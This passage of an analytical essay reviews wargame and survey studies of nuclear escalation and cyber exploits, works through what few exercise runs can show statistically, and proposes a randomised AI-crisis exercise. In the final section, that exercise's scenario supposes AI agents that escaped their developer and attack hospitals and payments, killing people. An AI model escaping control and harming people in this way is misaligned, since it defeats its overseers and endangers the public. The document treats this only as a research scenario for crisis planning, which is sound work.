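Reddie and Goldblum asked whether smaller, more specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. In their game, SIGNAL, three players each run a country for up to five rounds and score points for building, collecting resources and holding territory. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons. In 209 games these were all large, and in 216 games players also had low-yield weapons and weapons designed to disable electronics. Fixed rules decided the results, so no White team could influence them.

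The researchers then put similar situations to 208 people in a survey. The percentages below follow from their published statistical models.

| | Large weapons only | Smaller weapons as well |
|---|---|---|
| Games with any nuclear use | 73% | 73% |
| The same, leaving out the final round | 61% | 66% |
| Survey respondents who recommended nuclear use | 33% | 64% |
| Survey respondents who made it their first choice | 9% | 15% |

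The smaller weapons made almost no difference in the game, but in the survey they nearly doubled the share of people who recommended nuclear use. The gap between the two results is too large to attribute to chance, so at least one of them depends heavily on how the researchers asked the question.

The survey's format is a likely cause of the effect, because respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked and those with the smaller weapons had more nuclear actions to choose from. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only first choices, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The game was distorted in a different way, because players knew which round would be the last and nobody could retaliate against a strike in that round. In about one in eight of the games with only large weapons, the first nuclear strike came then. A researcher who had used only one of these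 methods would have had no reason to suspect that its design was distorting the results.

Overall rates of nuclear use are even less reliable than differences between versions of a game. The two RAND games in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* had opposite nuclear outcomes, and Reddie and Goldblum ask whether different conditions for winning would have changed their results.

### A hacked nuclear arsenal: 580 players

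The experiment in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* is closer to an AI crisis because its players face a new technology and cannot be sure of its effects. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, who also wrote up the 2017 Naval War College game on critical infrastructure, ran it for two years with 580 people in 115 teams. The players included soldiers, officials, academics, business people and students. About 71 per cent were American, and about one in six had nuclear expertise.

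Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of Our State, which has a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear power, Other State. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in a border region, declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, it invades, prepares its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario and chose from 16 types of action.

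The researchers varied two assumptions. One was whether Our State had an exploit, a way to hack into the system that controls Other State's nuclear weapons. The other was whether Our State's own system had a vulnerability that Other State could use in the same way. The researchers randomly assigned teams to the four resulting versions of the game. The briefings described each attack in nearly identical words, as very likely to work and able to prevent nuclear launches, but for an unknown length of time.

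There were three competing theories, and each predicted a different pattern:

- **Fear:** teams with a vulnerability use nuclear weapons early, before they lose control of them.
- **Restraint:** teams with a vulnerability hold back because they are unsure what would happen.
- **Overconfidence:** teams with an exploit become aggressive because they trust it too much.

| | Exploit and vulnerability | Exploit only | Vulnerability only | Neither |
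|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scenario: put nuclear forces on alert | 38% | 41% | 28% | 28% |
| First scenario: used nuclear weapons | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second scenario: used nuclear weapons | 11% | 21% | 0% | 0% |

The results did not support the fear theory. No team with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, and no team cited fear of hacking in its plan as a reason for using them. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second reported that it had restrained them. One wrote of "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real".

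Every team that used nuclear weapons had the exploit. If the four versions had about the same number of teams, only nine or ten teams used nuclear weapons, but chance alone would put them all in the same group, with or without the exploit, less than once in 300 times. The evidence for other differences in the table is weaker. The gap in nuclear alerts in the first scenario would appear by chance about one time in five, and the gap between 11 and 21 per cent may be a difference of three teams.

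The exploit also encouraged teams to attack Other State's nuclear forces by other means. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable those forces, and 39 of them included the cyberattack, often alongside air strikes or special forces. Players thought the cyberattack was less escalatory than bombing, partly because it was covert. Having a vulnerability of their own made teams more careful with the exploit at first, but by the second scenario 92 per cent of teams with both the exploit and the vulnerability used the exploit, compared with 82 per cent of teams with only the exploit.

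Schneider and colleagues conclude that players were overconfident. This is hard to judge because teams were briefed that the exploit would probably work, and a team that believes its briefing is not necessarily overconfident. Teams that had no exploit provide better evidence. In the second scenario, a little over 30 per cent of them still wrote one into their plans. Nothing in the materials they were given suggested that they could do this, so their confidence must have come from the players themselves.

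The researchers deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful. If it had made no difference, they could have concluded that weaker exploits would not matter either. But it did make a difference, and the result is weaker because a more realistic exploit might have had little effect. They recommend testing one. Players also do not always respond to what they hear about a technology, as Lamparth and colleagues found with an AI weapon's accuracy.

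The finding about automation rests mainly on what teams wrote. To make sure they could still retaliate if hackers cut off their leaders, some teams let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons or handed the decision to machines. One team told its commanders to retaliate against a successful cyberattack on the control system, even if no nuclear attack had occurred. These plans reduced the pressure to fire first but made accidental war more likely. They show that people may automate a dangerous decision out of fear, and a designer could build an AI crisis around that possibility. They are weaker evidence of how often people would do so.

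The experiment gives fairly good evidence about what a cabinet might try first, but almost none about what would follow. It had no opposing team and no White team to rule on the results, which kept all 115 teams comparable but also meant that nobody retaliated. By Schelling's definition it was not a game, and it could not show how Other State would have interpreted a cyberattack on its nuclear forces.

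### What four, seven or 26 runs can show

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times and Societal Warfare seven times, and its report on loss of control covers 26 games. If every group in one of these sets of games had made the same choice, how common would that choice be among all the groups that might have played?

If *p* is the true share of groups that would make the choice, and the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* groups make it is *p*ⁿ. The usual lower bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. With four runs, the bound is about 47 per cent, because 0.47⁴ is roughly 0.05. A choice that slightly fewer than half of all groups would make therefore still has about a one in twenty chance of appearing in all four runs.

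| Independent runs | Lower bound if every group agrees | Lower bound if one group differs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 25% |
| 7 | 65% | 48% |
| 26 | 89% | 83% |

To show that at least 95 per cent of groups would make a particular choice, organisers would need to see it in 59 runs in a row.

Even these figures are too generous for most exercises, because the formula assumes that the groups are a random sample of the people who matter. In Robot Insurgency, one of the four groups contained most of the current and former officials. Agreement among all four might suggest that the result does not depend on who plays, but it would not support a figure of 47 per cent for officials.

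Revising the scenario between runs, as RAND did with Robot Insurgency, also makes agreement between groups less meaningful. If organisers drop an option that nobody found interesting, later groups cannot choose it. The 26 games in the loss-of-control report were also split across five scenarios, with about five games each. Agreement among five groups gives a lower bound of only 55 per cent for that scenario.

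The games are not fully independent, since groups may share a facilitator, a briefing and a list of options. If the results of any two games have a correlation of just 0.1, 26 games contain about as much information as seven independent ones.

Analysts also tend to look for agreement after the games are over. In notes from 26 discussions, they are almost certain to find something that every group mentioned. The formula does not apply to a finding they picked because it was unanimous, so they have to choose the question before they look for agreement.

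None of these calculations detects an effect of the game's design. If White withholds the culprit's identity, every group may ask who did it because of that choice, no matter how many groups play.

### Swapping the perpetrator

An AI-crisis exercise could test one of its own threat assumptions by changing only the perpetrator. Participants in Robot Insurgency favoured different responses to a state than to a runaway AI agent, but only in discussion.

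Suppose the organisers want to know whether the perpetrator affects a cabinet's willingness to shut down data centres. They could proceed as follows:

1. **Write one scenario.** AI agents have disrupted hospitals and card payments, twelve people have died and more attacks are likely. In version A, a hostile state's armed forces control the agents. In version B, the agents have escaped from their developer and nobody controls them. The damage, the evidence, the list of options and the time allowed are the same.
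2. **Choose one result to measure.** After 90 minutes, does the group's written advice include shutting down data centres that the attack has not yet reached?
3. **Assign at random.** The organisers recruit enough people for 56 groups, spread the officials evenly, and draw lots to decide which 28 groups get each version.
4. **Change nothing until the end.** Facilitators read from a script, and players promise not to discuss the exercise. The people who classify the advice work from copies that do not name the perpetrator.
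5. **Publish the rule for judging the result before anyone plays.**

The last step determines whether the exercise can prove its organisers wrong. They might predict that 80 per cent of groups facing the runaway agent will order the shutdown, compared with 40 per cent of groups facing the state. If version B produces at least nine more shutdowns than version A, the result supports their prediction. If it produces at most three more, or fewer than version A, the result counts against the prediction. A difference of four to eight more is inconclusive.

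If the prediction is right, this rule will confirm it about four times in five and count against it about once in a hundred. If the perpetrator makes no difference, the rule will count against the prediction about five times in six. No rule could do nearly as well with two groups per version.

A result that contradicted the prediction would suggest that cabinets react mainly to the damage, as players in the 2017 Naval War College game said they did. One plan for shutting down data centres might then serve for both threats, although other parts of the response, such as whom to telephone, might still need to differ.

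It is difficult to change only the perpetrator, because players may assume that a state will stop when it gets what it wants and that an AI agent will keep spreading, even if the briefing says neither. The organisers should therefore ask each player afterwards what they expected to happen next. If expectations differed greatly between the two sets of groups, the organisers could run a new experiment with the same rate of spread stated in both briefings and check whether the gap remains.

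The organisers could test the effect of the players' stated objective in the same way. All the groups would face the runaway agent, but half would have orders to restore services as fast as possible and half to prevent further attacks. If the first half keep the data centres running and the second half shut them down, a finding that "officials favour a shutdown" mostly reflects their orders. Games with AI players have already shown how much an assigned goal might matter, but humans would make this decision in a real crisis.

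Both tests can use the same 56 groups. Fourteen would play each combination of perpetrator and objective, so each test would still compare 28 groups with 28. This sample is large enough for the two main questions, but too small to tell whether the objective matters more for one perpetrator than for the other. It is smaller than the 115 teams that played the cyber-nuclear game, and RAND has already run hundreds of sessions in its AI series.

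If the perpetrator makes a difference, the organisers should test whether that difference persists when they change other parts of the game. They could replace the hospitals with a port, let players write their own orders instead of choosing from a list, or add a team that plays the hostile state. Each change removes one feature of the original design that might have produced the result. Serving officials should play some of these later versions, because the exercise is supposed to be about their decisions.
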